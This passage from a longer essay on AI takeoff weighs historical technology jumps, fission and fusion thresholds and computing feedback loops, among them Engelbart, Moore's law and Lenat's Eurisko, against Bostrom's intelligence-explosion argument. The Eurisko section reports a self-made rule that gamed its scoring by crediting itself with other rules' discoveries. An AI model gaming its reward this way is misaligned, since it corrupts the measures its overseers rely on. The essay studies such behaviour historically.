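Some of the ten events followed a clear rise in effort. The *Daily Mail* offered a large cash prize for flying the Atlantic, and several teams prepared to compete once the war was over. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable and kept raising money when others had lost interest. After the first cable failed, the second took eight years, mostly because of a lack of support. More money would probably have made the second jump happen sooner, but not made it much bigger.

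In other cases the effort went into something people had little use for. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) of AI Impacts attributes many of the jumps in ship size and building height to someone having the means and the desire to build on that scale with existing materials and methods, and so does not count them as major technological advances. The Paris Gun may be similar. Germany built it to frighten Parisians, and a weapon that fired so high may have been feasible for years before anyone wanted one.

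It was hard to recognise beforehand that progress was becoming easier. Physicists thought the leading theory of superconductivity, from 1957, ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. An observer in 1985 would have called further progress nearly impossible. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, many others began to test similar materials, and the 140-year jump came the next year. Conditions were favourable for only about a year before the jump. Korzekwa found that until just before a major advance, experts usually disagreed about which methods would work. Few of the researchers who raced to build the first laser expected the winning design to succeed.

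He also noticed that progress in a field usually speeds up before a major advance. For example, after a long period of slow improvement, other intense light sources appeared two or three decades before the laser of 1960. But he started from advances that people had proposed as possible jumps, so he could not tell how often progress sped up and no major advance followed, which a forecaster would need to know. He also thought the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000 might explain the whole pattern, and he saw about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

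The type of measure was a better guide to where jumps occurred. AI Impacts separated "features", such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well a product does its main job, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting those that were not robust, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that measured a product's main job had no large jumps. One explanation is that people work steadily on whatever matters most to them, which leaves less room for a sudden gain. Grace asked whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them, but did not answer the question. She also warned that jumps in product features may just be easier for outsiders to spot.

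If the explanation is right, high effort favours smooth progress, and a jump is more likely when somebody suddenly starts trying to improve a neglected measure. AI is no longer neglected, so this evidence gives little reason to think that more effort near human level would cause a jump.

All of this evidence starts from jumps and looks back at what preceded them. Grace's test in *Superintelligence 6* starts instead from public funding for renewable energy, which surged around 1980 and later fell back. She chose renewable energy before she knew the result, partly because she expected its funding to have been unstable. If research funding directly controlled the pace of progress, progress should have sped up and then slowed, but the curves she found were nearly straight.

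Funding could have mattered in at least two ways without changing the slope of the curves. Research takes years to reach products, which would spread the effect of a short surge over a long period. Public budgets also leave out what companies spent and what they learned from building more equipment. Grace's test covers only half of Bostrom's argument, because she had no evidence that renewable energy had become easier to improve when the money arrived.

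### Jumps and lasting changes in growth

A jump raises the level of a quantity once, while explosive growth raises its growth rate and keeps it high. The Egyptian pyramids were a jump without explosive growth. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, the record height for a structure rose from 62.5 to 146.5 metres, but nobody then built anything taller for almost 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

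Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in that rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that someone should check. Korzekwa suggests that this happens because the first version of a technology is usually poor, which leaves its developers many easy improvements to make, and because they learn more once people start to use it. His main counterexample is computer hardware, where progress stayed smooth through several changes of underlying technology.

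The next table applies the loose rule, a fivefold rise in growth that lasts for three doublings, to six trends whose growth changed.

| Trend | Progress before | Progress after | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest artificial light | 0.5% a year | 90% a year for 65 years | met |
| Greatest altitude of an object | 1.5% a year, 1803–1918 | 9% a year, 1918–1957 | met |
| Warmest superconductor | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | not met: too few doublings |
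| Fastest aircraft | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | not met: too few doublings |
| Telecommunications (bandwidth × distance) | doubled every 6 years | doubled every 2 years | not met: threefold rise |
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubled every 104 years | doubled every 43 years | not met: 2.4-fold rise |

Superconductors had reached about 125 kelvin by 1988, less than two doublings above the 1986 record. Three doublings would have required 280 kelvin, which is nearly room temperature. The altitude figures end just before the pellets of 1957, which travelled so far that including them would make the acceleration much larger.

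Artificial light is the clearest example of explosive growth in the table, but it is not among the ten large jumps. A forecaster who looked only for jumps would therefore have missed it, though they would have included the Great Eastern. Artificial light broke from its earlier trend in 1943 with the argon flash, an explosive light source from the Manhattan Project. AI Impacts measured this as a jump of about 1,000 years, but Grace did not consider it robust because the earlier record was so sparse. Lasers then sustained the growth for decades.

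The strict rule is of little use for these trends, because records rise in steps and a single step can pass the rule without any growth afterwards, as the Great Eastern does. Nine of the ten large jumps at least doubled the old record. The exception is the George Washington Bridge, whose span was 1.9 times the previous longest.

### Coding

Each of AI Impacts' 38 trends counts as one case.

- *Rising effort:* mixed. It is clear for the telegraph cables and the transatlantic flight, but there is no systematic record for most trends.
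- *Falling difficulty:* mixed. New methods or materials made some advances possible, but others, such as the Great Eastern, needed only the will to build them.
- *Feedback:* weak. A longer bridge or a taller tower teaches engineers something, but does not otherwise help them to build the next one.
- *Outcome:* a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38. At least two trends, artificial light and altitude, met the loose rule, not counting explosives. The strict rule does not suit records that rise in steps.

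These trends cannot go into the main count of favourable periods, because nobody recorded effort and difficulty before looking at the outcome. They do limit how common jumps can be, since large, robust jumps occurred in at most about a third of the trends in which people expected to find them, and in perhaps a tenth of Sempere's broader sample. The renewable-energy test is the only case here that begins with a rise in effort, and it counts as a partly favourable period with no explosive transition.

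## Nuclear fission and nuclear fusion

Nuclear weapons were the second-largest jump on AI Impacts' list, and physicists could calculate beforehand what a nuclear explosion would require. Fission splits heavy nuclei such as uranium, and fusion joins light ones such as hydrogen. In the 1950s both had a sound theory, government money and a known threshold. Fission had gone from discovery to a working bomb in less than seven years. Controlled fusion did not release more energy than experimenters put into the target until December 2022, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity.

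### The multiplication factor

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the American bomb project, wrote that the project's success depended entirely on getting k above 1.

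If a pile of uranium starts with N₀ neutrons, the number after g generations is

N = N₀ · k^g

The table starts each pile with 1,000 neutrons.

| Generations | k = 0.99 | k = 1 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 366 | 1,000 | 2,705 |
| 500 | 7 | 1,000 | about 145,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | about 21 million |

Uranium also emits a few neutrons on its own. If S of these neutrons appear in each generation and k is below 1, the population settles at S/(1 − k). With 1,000 new neutrons per generation, it levels off at 10,000 when k is 0.9, at 100,000 when k is 0.99 and at a million when k is 0.999. At k = 1 it no longer levels off, and above 1 it grows exponentially until something stops it. So even if engineers raise k in small, steady steps, the pile's behaviour changes completely when k reaches 1.

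### What physicists expected

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of obtaining useful energy from splitting atoms as "moonshine", as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). That was a fair judgement of the experiments of the time, in which most of the particles fired at atoms missed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought about the remark that autumn. He realised that the reaction would keep itself going if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, though he did not know of such an element.

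Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938. Edward Teller, who later worked on the bomb, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who went on to build the first reactor, called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When a colleague pressed him, he estimated the chance at 10%, and the colleague replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. By Leo Szilard's account, Fermi thought it prudent to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it prudent to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

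A forecaster who relied on base rates would probably have given a lower probability than Fermi did. People had adopted coal and oil over many decades, and no new source of energy had changed warfare or industry within six years of its discovery. The record for explosives was even less promising. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), by 1940, about a thousand years after the invention of gunpowder, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight.

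The base rate for energy sources was a better guide to nuclear electricity than to nuclear weapons. No nuclear plant supplied a public grid until 1954, and nuclear power now provides only about a tenth of the world's electricity. A forecast based on that rate would have failed for weapons, because a government needed only a few working devices and did not have to replace existing power stations.

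### The measurements from 1939 to 1942

In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and a French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie each found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to *Leo Szilard*, a short history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. That made a chain reaction possible in principle, but a real reactor would also lose neutrons through its sides and to impurities. In August 1940 the head of the work at Columbia University reported that his group had not proved a chain reaction possible and was even further from proving it impossible.

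Fermi's group found a way to measure k without building a reactor. In July 1941 they built a graphite cube about 8 feet on each side, containing 7 tons of uranium oxide. They put a neutron source near the bottom and measured the number of neutrons at different points. Later piles of this kind let them calculate k for an infinitely large pile with the same materials and layout, from which no neutrons would escape.

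| Date | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | neutrons released per neutron absorbed | about 2 |
| Autumn 1941 | k with commercial uranium oxide | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | k with purer oxide | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | k with highly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| December 1942 | k of the first reactor, including losses through its sides | 1.0006 |

When Fermi reported a k of 0.87, everyone agreed that purer materials and a better layout would raise it, but nobody was certain it would pass 1. Most of the later gain came from purity. The commercial oxide contained 2 to 5% impurities, and in 1942 a chemical works in St. Louis began to purify it by the ton. Graphite makers cut their product's neutron absorption by about 20%. Smyth also reports that the price of uranium metal fell from about $1,000 to $22 a pound. Between autumn 1941 and July 1942, k rose by only 16%, which was enough to bring it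 above 1.

The group in Chicago then built the reactor from layers of graphite and uranium, and measured the neutrons inside as it grew. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a report that stayed secret until 1951, lists the results.

| Layers | Neutron activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared / activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
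| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

It is much easier to tell when the reaction will become self-sustaining from the ratio in the last column than from the activity column alone. The ratio would stay constant if k for an infinite pile of these materials were exactly 1. Because k was above 1, the ratio fell towards zero as the pile grew, and it would reach zero at the size where the reaction could sustain itself. Fermi's group could extend the curve to predict that this would happen at about the 56th layer.

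The pile reached the critical size at three-quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates, and Fermi concluded that k was about 0.003 or 0.004 higher than the small experiments had indicated. His group had built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if k fell short, but they never needed to.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, the reactor ran for 28 minutes on 2 December 1942 and reached about half a watt. With all the control strips out, its output doubled only about once a minute. Growth was this slow because about 1% of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some by as much as a minute, and k was so close to 1 that the reaction could not grow without them.

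A bomb does not depend on these late neutrons. If the number of neutrons doubles in each generation, about 80 generations are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. In a bomb, that takes less than a millionth of a second.

The reactor did not prove that a bomb would work. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, nobody had measured how many neutrons fast-neutron fission releases, and a bomb depends on this kind of fission. Smyth says that the designers of the plutonium plant had to investigate every possible cause of failure, however unlikely, and that much of this work was never used. In 1944 the scientists found that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for their simplest bomb design, so they had to develop a more difficult design that squeezed the plutonium with ordinary explosives. They tested it in New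 Mexico on 16 July 1945, and it released as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons of TNT.

### The jump in explosive power

By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that the 7,000-year jump on AI Impacts' list still exceeds 3,000 years under two other ways of drawing the earlier trend. The study attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. The chain reaction made it possible to release that energy, but a large k would have achieved little if each fission had released no more energy than a chemical reaction.

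Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to manufacture, or $111,000 including the cost of the whole project, while TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure excludes the casing and other parts of a finished bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, estimates that the wartime bombs, including development costs, were about as cheap a way to kill people as firebombing, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons were ten times cheaper.

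The programme cost $20–26 billion in 2014 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* puts this at roughly 1% of American output in 1943, spread over a few years, and suggests that the government spent so much because it could already see a large jump ahead. In 1941, one contract for work on the chain reaction was worth only $9,500. Most of the money came after the evidence that the problem was solvable, so the rise in effort resulted partly from falling difficulty. If the same is true elsewhere, Bostrom's two conditions are not independent pieces of evidence.

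The jump also led to faster growth. According to Grace, the best explosive in 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT for its weight, so explosive power had doubled about every 18 months since 1945. Before then, one doubling had taken about six centuries, at the rate implied by AI Impacts' 7,000 years. Explosive power therefore easily meets the loose rule. Designers have hardly improved on the 1960 figure, so this growth ended after about ten doublings.

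### The threshold for fusion

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, which makes it a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson calculated how hot and dense the plasma must be, and how long it must last, for a useful reactor. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains his reasoning and extends it to plasmas that leak heat.

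Below about 50 million degrees, the plasma loses more energy as radiation than the reaction returns to it, whatever its density. Above that temperature, the plasma can sustain itself if the reaction heats it as fast as heat leaks out. Leaving radiation aside, the two rates are equal when

n · τ = 12T / (R · E)

Here n is the density of the fuel, T is its temperature in units of energy, and τ is the confinement time, which measures how well the plasma holds its heat. R is the reaction rate at that temperature, and E is the energy that each reaction leaves in the plasma. Multiplying n · τ by T gives the triple product, the usual measure of progress. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnets, needs a triple product of about 10²¹ keV·s/m³ to produce as much fusion power as its operators use to heat the plasma.

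Lawson calculated the threshold but not how hard it would be to reach. He did not consider how to hold the plasma in place, and he assumed that no heat escaped by conduction. A hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had already released vast amounts of energy from fusion, but it used a fission bomb to compress and heat the fuel, a method unsuited to a power station.

### Early optimism and ZETA

Many physicists expected quick success. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist presiding over a United Nations conference, predicted that researchers would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine ZETA was producing neutrons, apparently from fusion in a plasma at about 5 million degrees. John Cockcroft, who ran their laboratory, said he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from true thermonuclear fusion, in which the whole plasma is hot enough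 to react.

The laboratory withdrew the claim in May. The neutrons had come from a small number of particles that instabilities in the plasma had accelerated to high speed. Such particles slow down far faster than they fuse, so accelerating a small number of them is not a practical way to run a reactor. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists ZETA's temperature as only about a million degrees and its triple product as about a millionth of what a tokamak needs to break even.

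### Decades of progress and the obstacles along the way

Progress over the next four decades was very fast by most standards.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Share of breakeven level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 1/1,000,000 |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1/50,000 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/40 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/8 |
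| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4/5 |

From 1969 to 1995, the best tokamak's triple product doubled about every 1.7 years. At that pace, tokamaks would have reached the breakeven level within another year, but thirty years later none had beaten the 1995 record.

The table makes TFTR look closer to breakeven than it was. Its record plasma was hotter than the ideal temperature, and the fusion power was only 16% of the heating power. JET, a British-based machine, reached 63% in 1997 with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu warn that longer confinement can make up for low density, and higher density for short confinement, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature.

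Several obstacles became clear only through experiments. Plasmas twisted and broke out of their magnetic fields, as ZETA's did. In more stable machines, turbulence carried heat out much faster than early theory predicted, and atoms knocked off the walls cooled the plasma. New methods could also lose heat too quickly. In 2018 the company General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma to nearly 200 times its original density, expecting this to heat it too. The compression took 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50, and the temperature of the nuclei rose by only 5%.

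Money also explains part of the delay. American funding rose steeply in the 1970s after the oil crisis but later fell, and governments took decades to agree on and build a larger machine. JET set records for the total energy from one experiment when it ran again with deuterium and tritium in 2021 and 2023, but its operators were preparing for the larger machine, not trying to beat the old record for gain.

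Researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers instead of magnets to compress a small capsule of fuel. They had aimed for ignition by 2012, but in 2013 their best shot released only about 1% of the laser energy. The energy released rose tenfold over the next seven years, then almost eightfold between February and August 2021, once heat from the first reactions began to ignite the surrounding fuel. In December 2022 a shot released 3.1 megajoules from about 2 megajoules of laser light. In April 2025 another released 8.6 megajoules, 4.13 times the laser energy.

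Even the threshold for this method had been set too low. Wurzel and Hsu now put it at three times the idealised value, because about half of the heating comes too late to help and some heat escapes. By comparison, Fermi's error in k was less than half a percent.

Fusion is still far from commercial use in 2026. The gain of 4.13 compares the fusion energy only with the laser light that reached the target, and the lasers draw many times more energy as electricity than they deliver as light. A laser power station would probably need a gain of about 100, and a magnetic one about 20. Under the schedules available in August 2025, the privately built tokamak SPARC would reach its planned performance in 2027 and the international tokamak ITER in 2039. Both dates had slipped since 2022.

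### When a threshold should outweigh a base rate

In 1933 a forecaster had no measurement to set against the slow history of explosives, and in 1939 only an encouraging count of neutrons, so Fermi's estimate of 10% was reasonable at the time. The outcome was still uncertain in 1941, when k was 0.87. Strong evidence arrived only when k reached 1.007 in July 1942, three years before the first bomb. After that, the history of explosives was hardly relevant to whether a chain reaction would work.

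Fusion also had a calculated threshold, but researchers had less reason to be confident of reaching it. In 1941 fission researchers needed to raise k by 15%, whereas in 1957 fusion researchers needed to raise the triple product about a millionfold. Fission researchers could also test their materials in a small pile and calculate how a large one would behave, and they knew that purer materials would help. Fusion researchers could learn much less about a large, hot plasma from a small, cool one, because new kinds of instability and heat loss appeared as the machines improved.

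A threshold should therefore count for more than a base rate when researchers can directly measure how far they are from it and know from experiments how to close the gap. This lesson rests on only two programmes, and the difference between them is easier to see in hindsight. In 1995, tokamak researchers also had a small, measured gap and a long record of narrowing it, but they did not reach breakeven in the next thirty years.

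### Coding

The tracked quantity is explosive power per kilogram for fission, and the energy gain of the best controlled experiment for fusion.

| | Fission, 1939–1945 | Fusion, from 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| *Rising effort* | yes: from small contracts to about 1% of a year's output | yes in the 1950s and 1970s, but not throughout |
| *Falling difficulty* | yes: purer materials brought k above 1 | apparently: a known threshold and steadily better machines |
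| *Feedback* | very strong among neutrons, weak in the research itself | weak until 2021, then strong within the burning fuel |
| *Outcome* | loose rule; strict rule not applicable | neither rule so far |

Fusion could still meet the loose rule. The best gain barely changed between 1997 and 2021, then rose sixfold by April 2025, just short of three doublings. But gain also grew quickly in the 1990s, and the recent growth is less than twice as fast as it was then.

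Nuclear fission and nuclear fusion add two favourable periods to the count, one of which led to an explosive transition under the loose rule. This one-in-two rate cannot be generalised to large research programmes, because these two were chosen for their contrasting outcomes.

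## Computing and AI before large language models

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and programmers use programs to write other programs. Computing therefore had a feedback loop decades before AI systems began helping with AI research. It also had periods when funding rose quickly and experts expected human-level machines soon, so its history is the closest comparison for Bostrom's argument.

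### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out to build such a loop on purpose. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed using computers to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He had in mind a whole way of working that would combine human hunches with better concepts, methods and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks" (quoted in Nielsen, 2015). His team would use each tool it made to build the next, a strategy he called bootstrapping.

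By 1968 the team had a working system, and Engelbart demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a computer mouse, on-screen text editing, linked documents and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Other organisations later spread the mouse and linked documents across the world over several decades.

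In 2008 Hanson used Engelbart's team as a test case in a series of blog posts, later collected with Yudkowsky's replies in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and finally emerges able to dominate most industries. Hanson noted that tools often help improve each other, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

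Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of, although he never claimed that his team could take over the world. He recognised the potential of computers early, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. But the tools did not make his team dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

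Yudkowsky agreed that a secret version of the project would have failed, but he thought it would have failed because computers did so little of the hard thinking. A word processor saves typing, but the writer still has to work out the argument. If Engelbart overestimated the share of intellectual work that goes into typing by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would really have been 2%. The team also depended on outsiders for chips, electricity and most new ideas. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

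He illustrated the weakness of such loops with a program that makes other programs run faster and is then applied to itself. Suppose that the first pass makes it 20% faster, and that the extra speed lets it find a further 4%, then 0.8%, and so on. If g is the first gain and k is the size of each gain relative to the one before, then

total gain = g + g·k + g·k² + … = g / (1 − k)

With g = 20% and k = 0.2, the total levels off at 25%, however many times the program runs on itself. A uranium pile with a multiplication factor below 1 shows the same levelling-off.

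Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than 1950 equipment did. Yudkowsky answered that most gains in office work were irrelevant, because only gains that go into making better tools can compound. Neither had measurements of how productive Engelbart's team was, but their explanations lead to different forecasts about AI. If Hanson is right, a small group with excellent AI would still depend on the rest of the world for countless small improvements. If Yudkowsky is right, that dependence would shrink as the AI took over the thinking.

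### Chips that help to design chips

Chip design has a stronger feedback loop, and economists have measured its speed. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. A modern processor has tens of billions, too many to draw by hand, so designers describe what a circuit should do in a language similar to a programming language. Software translates the description into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. Other programs simulate the circuit to find errors before a factory makes it, and calculate the patterns that light will print on the silicon. All this software runs on existing chips, so each generation of chips helps engineers design a more complicated one.

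The result was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth stayed close to that rate, about 41% a year, for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided firms' spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. Sustaining the growth took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

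Their accounting uses a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate hardly changed while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution to that rate must have fallen to about one eighteenth of its old level. That is a fall of almost 7% a year, or a halving about every ten years. The exact multiple is uncertain, partly because firms also spent research money on goals other than packing more transistors onto a chip.

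Researchers in 2014 had far better computers than researchers in 1971. The 18-fold increase therefore measures how much harder the work became even with that help, and would presumably have been larger without it. Rising difficulty more than cancelled the feedback from better computers, and the pace held only because firms kept hiring. They could afford to because better chips sold in greater numbers, a second feedback loop that runs through revenue.

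Bloom and colleagues also estimated how quickly difficulty rises as chips improve. If A is the number of transistors on a chip and S the number of researchers, their result for semiconductors is roughly

growth rate of A = c · S · A^(−0.2)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A then calls for about 15% more researchers to keep growth at the same pace. With S fixed, this is the equation used earlier for machine intelligence with a = 0.8, so growth slows in percentage terms. Had the number of researchers stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that A would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014. In fact it rose about three-million-fold.

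Under the same equation, growth could accelerate if computers did the research themselves. The supply of researchers would then grow as chips improved, and growth would accelerate as long as that supply rose by more than 15% with each doubling of A. If it rose in proportion to A, the exponent a would be 1.8, well into the explosive range. This calculation ignores the time needed to build factories and run experiments, and it assumes that a relationship from one period would hold under very different conditions. But it implies that the history of chips is evidence against an explosion only while people do most of the research.

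Yudkowsky had reached a similar view without these figures. He did not think the existing loop of using computers to make computers was enough to sustain a k above 1. He also noted that no country or company ever turned an early lead in computing into a lasting, growing advantage over everyone else, as a group with a much stronger loop might have done.

Computing accelerated sharply once, but before computers could do much to help design better computers. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus found a large break in the trend around the Second World War, after which computer performance for a given cost improved by about 45% a year. The break came with the switch from mechanical to electronic machines, when people still did nearly all the design work.

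### Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules

Engineers use chips to design new chips, but chips do not redesign themselves. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to make software improve itself with Eurisko, a program that could revise the rules it used to search for improvements.

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program from 1976 that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. AM began with concepts such as sets and with 243 rules of thumb, or heuristics. One heuristic was that when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the overlap should become a new concept. According to *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), AM arrived at prime numbers this way, and another heuristic then led it to conjecture that every even number is a sum of primes. Its discoveries then dried up because it could create new subjects but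 not new heuristics suited to them.

Lenat responded by making heuristics one of the subjects that the program explored. Eurisko's best-known result came from a war game called Traveller. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how players met in San Mateo, California, in July 1981 with fleets of spaceships they had designed on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Each ship involved some fifty design choices. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that he started the program with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko simulated battles between variants, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into new design rules.

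After about 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat had never played the game before the tournament, but the fleet won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships.

Most of Eurisko's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat wrote that little of this would apply to real naval design. He checked the program's output after about every 12 hours of running, deleted poor rules and rewarded good ones. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and Eurisko with 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

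Eurisko was less successful at improving itself. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics it produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Its attempts to change its own control code always led to bugs. One new rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. To prevent this kind of error, Lenat had to protect part of the code from changes by the program. Another rule recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had written, but the problem ended when Eurisko deleted that rule among the first.

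Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics, which had turned out to be much harder than Lenat first thought. Lenat explained why in a 1983 paper. AM worked by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of the changes produced anything useful. Almost every change to a heuristic made it useless, because many heuristics took up more than a page and had no such natural relationship to Lisp.

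To remedy this, Lenat divided each heuristic into many small parts with fixed purposes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce good heuristics again. This explains why AM stalled, but not why Eurisko did, since Lenat believed in 1983 that Eurisko was working. Yudkowsky later wrote that Eurisko also stalled and that Lenat could not take it any further. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search, so its changes were either blind or followed simple fixed procedures.

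Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, offered an explanation that applies to self-improvement more generally. A fixed set of concepts can be combined in only so many ways, so a discovery program must be able to build further concepts from the ones it discovers. The heuristic that took AM from collections of objects to numbers could not process its own results, and it never worked again. When a program can reuse its results, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and the program must keep getting better at choosing which to try.

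In late 1984 Lenat turned to a different approach and began Cyc, a project to write down a large body of everyday knowledge by hand. He expected that once a program had enough of this knowledge, people could teach it by giving it things to read and asking it questions. The project continued for decades without the rapid learning he had hoped for.

### The boom of the 1960s

Eurisko was largely one researcher's project. The wider field went through two periods when funding increased greatly and prominent researchers predicted dramatic progress.

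By 1960 the optimists could cite real results. The Logic Theorist, written by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw in 1956, had proved dozens of theorems from a standard work on logic. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against itself. Computers were getting faster and cheaper every year. In a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year Good judged it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine in the twentieth century. He argued, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines.

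Government funding was modest by later standards. In 1963 the Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Defense Department, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included AI research. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of the field, the agency then provided about $3 million a year until the 1970s and also supported groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. By 1966 the US government had separately spent about $20 million on machine translation.

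Funding fell before the dates given in the forecasts. A US advisory committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government largely stopped paying for it. In Britain, a critical 1973 review by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep cuts, and American military funders became more selective at about the same time. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world chess champion in a match, about thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted.

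Their main mistake was to assume that methods which solved small problems would also solve large ones. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. A program that looks four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, has to consider about 1.5 million sequences, and one that looks eight moves ahead about 2 trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only two moves further. Ignoring many of the sequences helps a great deal, but the number still multiplies with every extra move. Because of this growth, which Lighthill called a "combinatorial explosion", the programs' ability improved slowly.

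Researchers had also misjudged which tasks were hard. Proving theorems seemed to require great intelligence, but recognising a chair or understanding a children's story did not, because people do the last two without noticing any effort. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had made the same mistake when he expected computers to help people think by handling the symbols that express their thoughts.

### The boom of the 1980s

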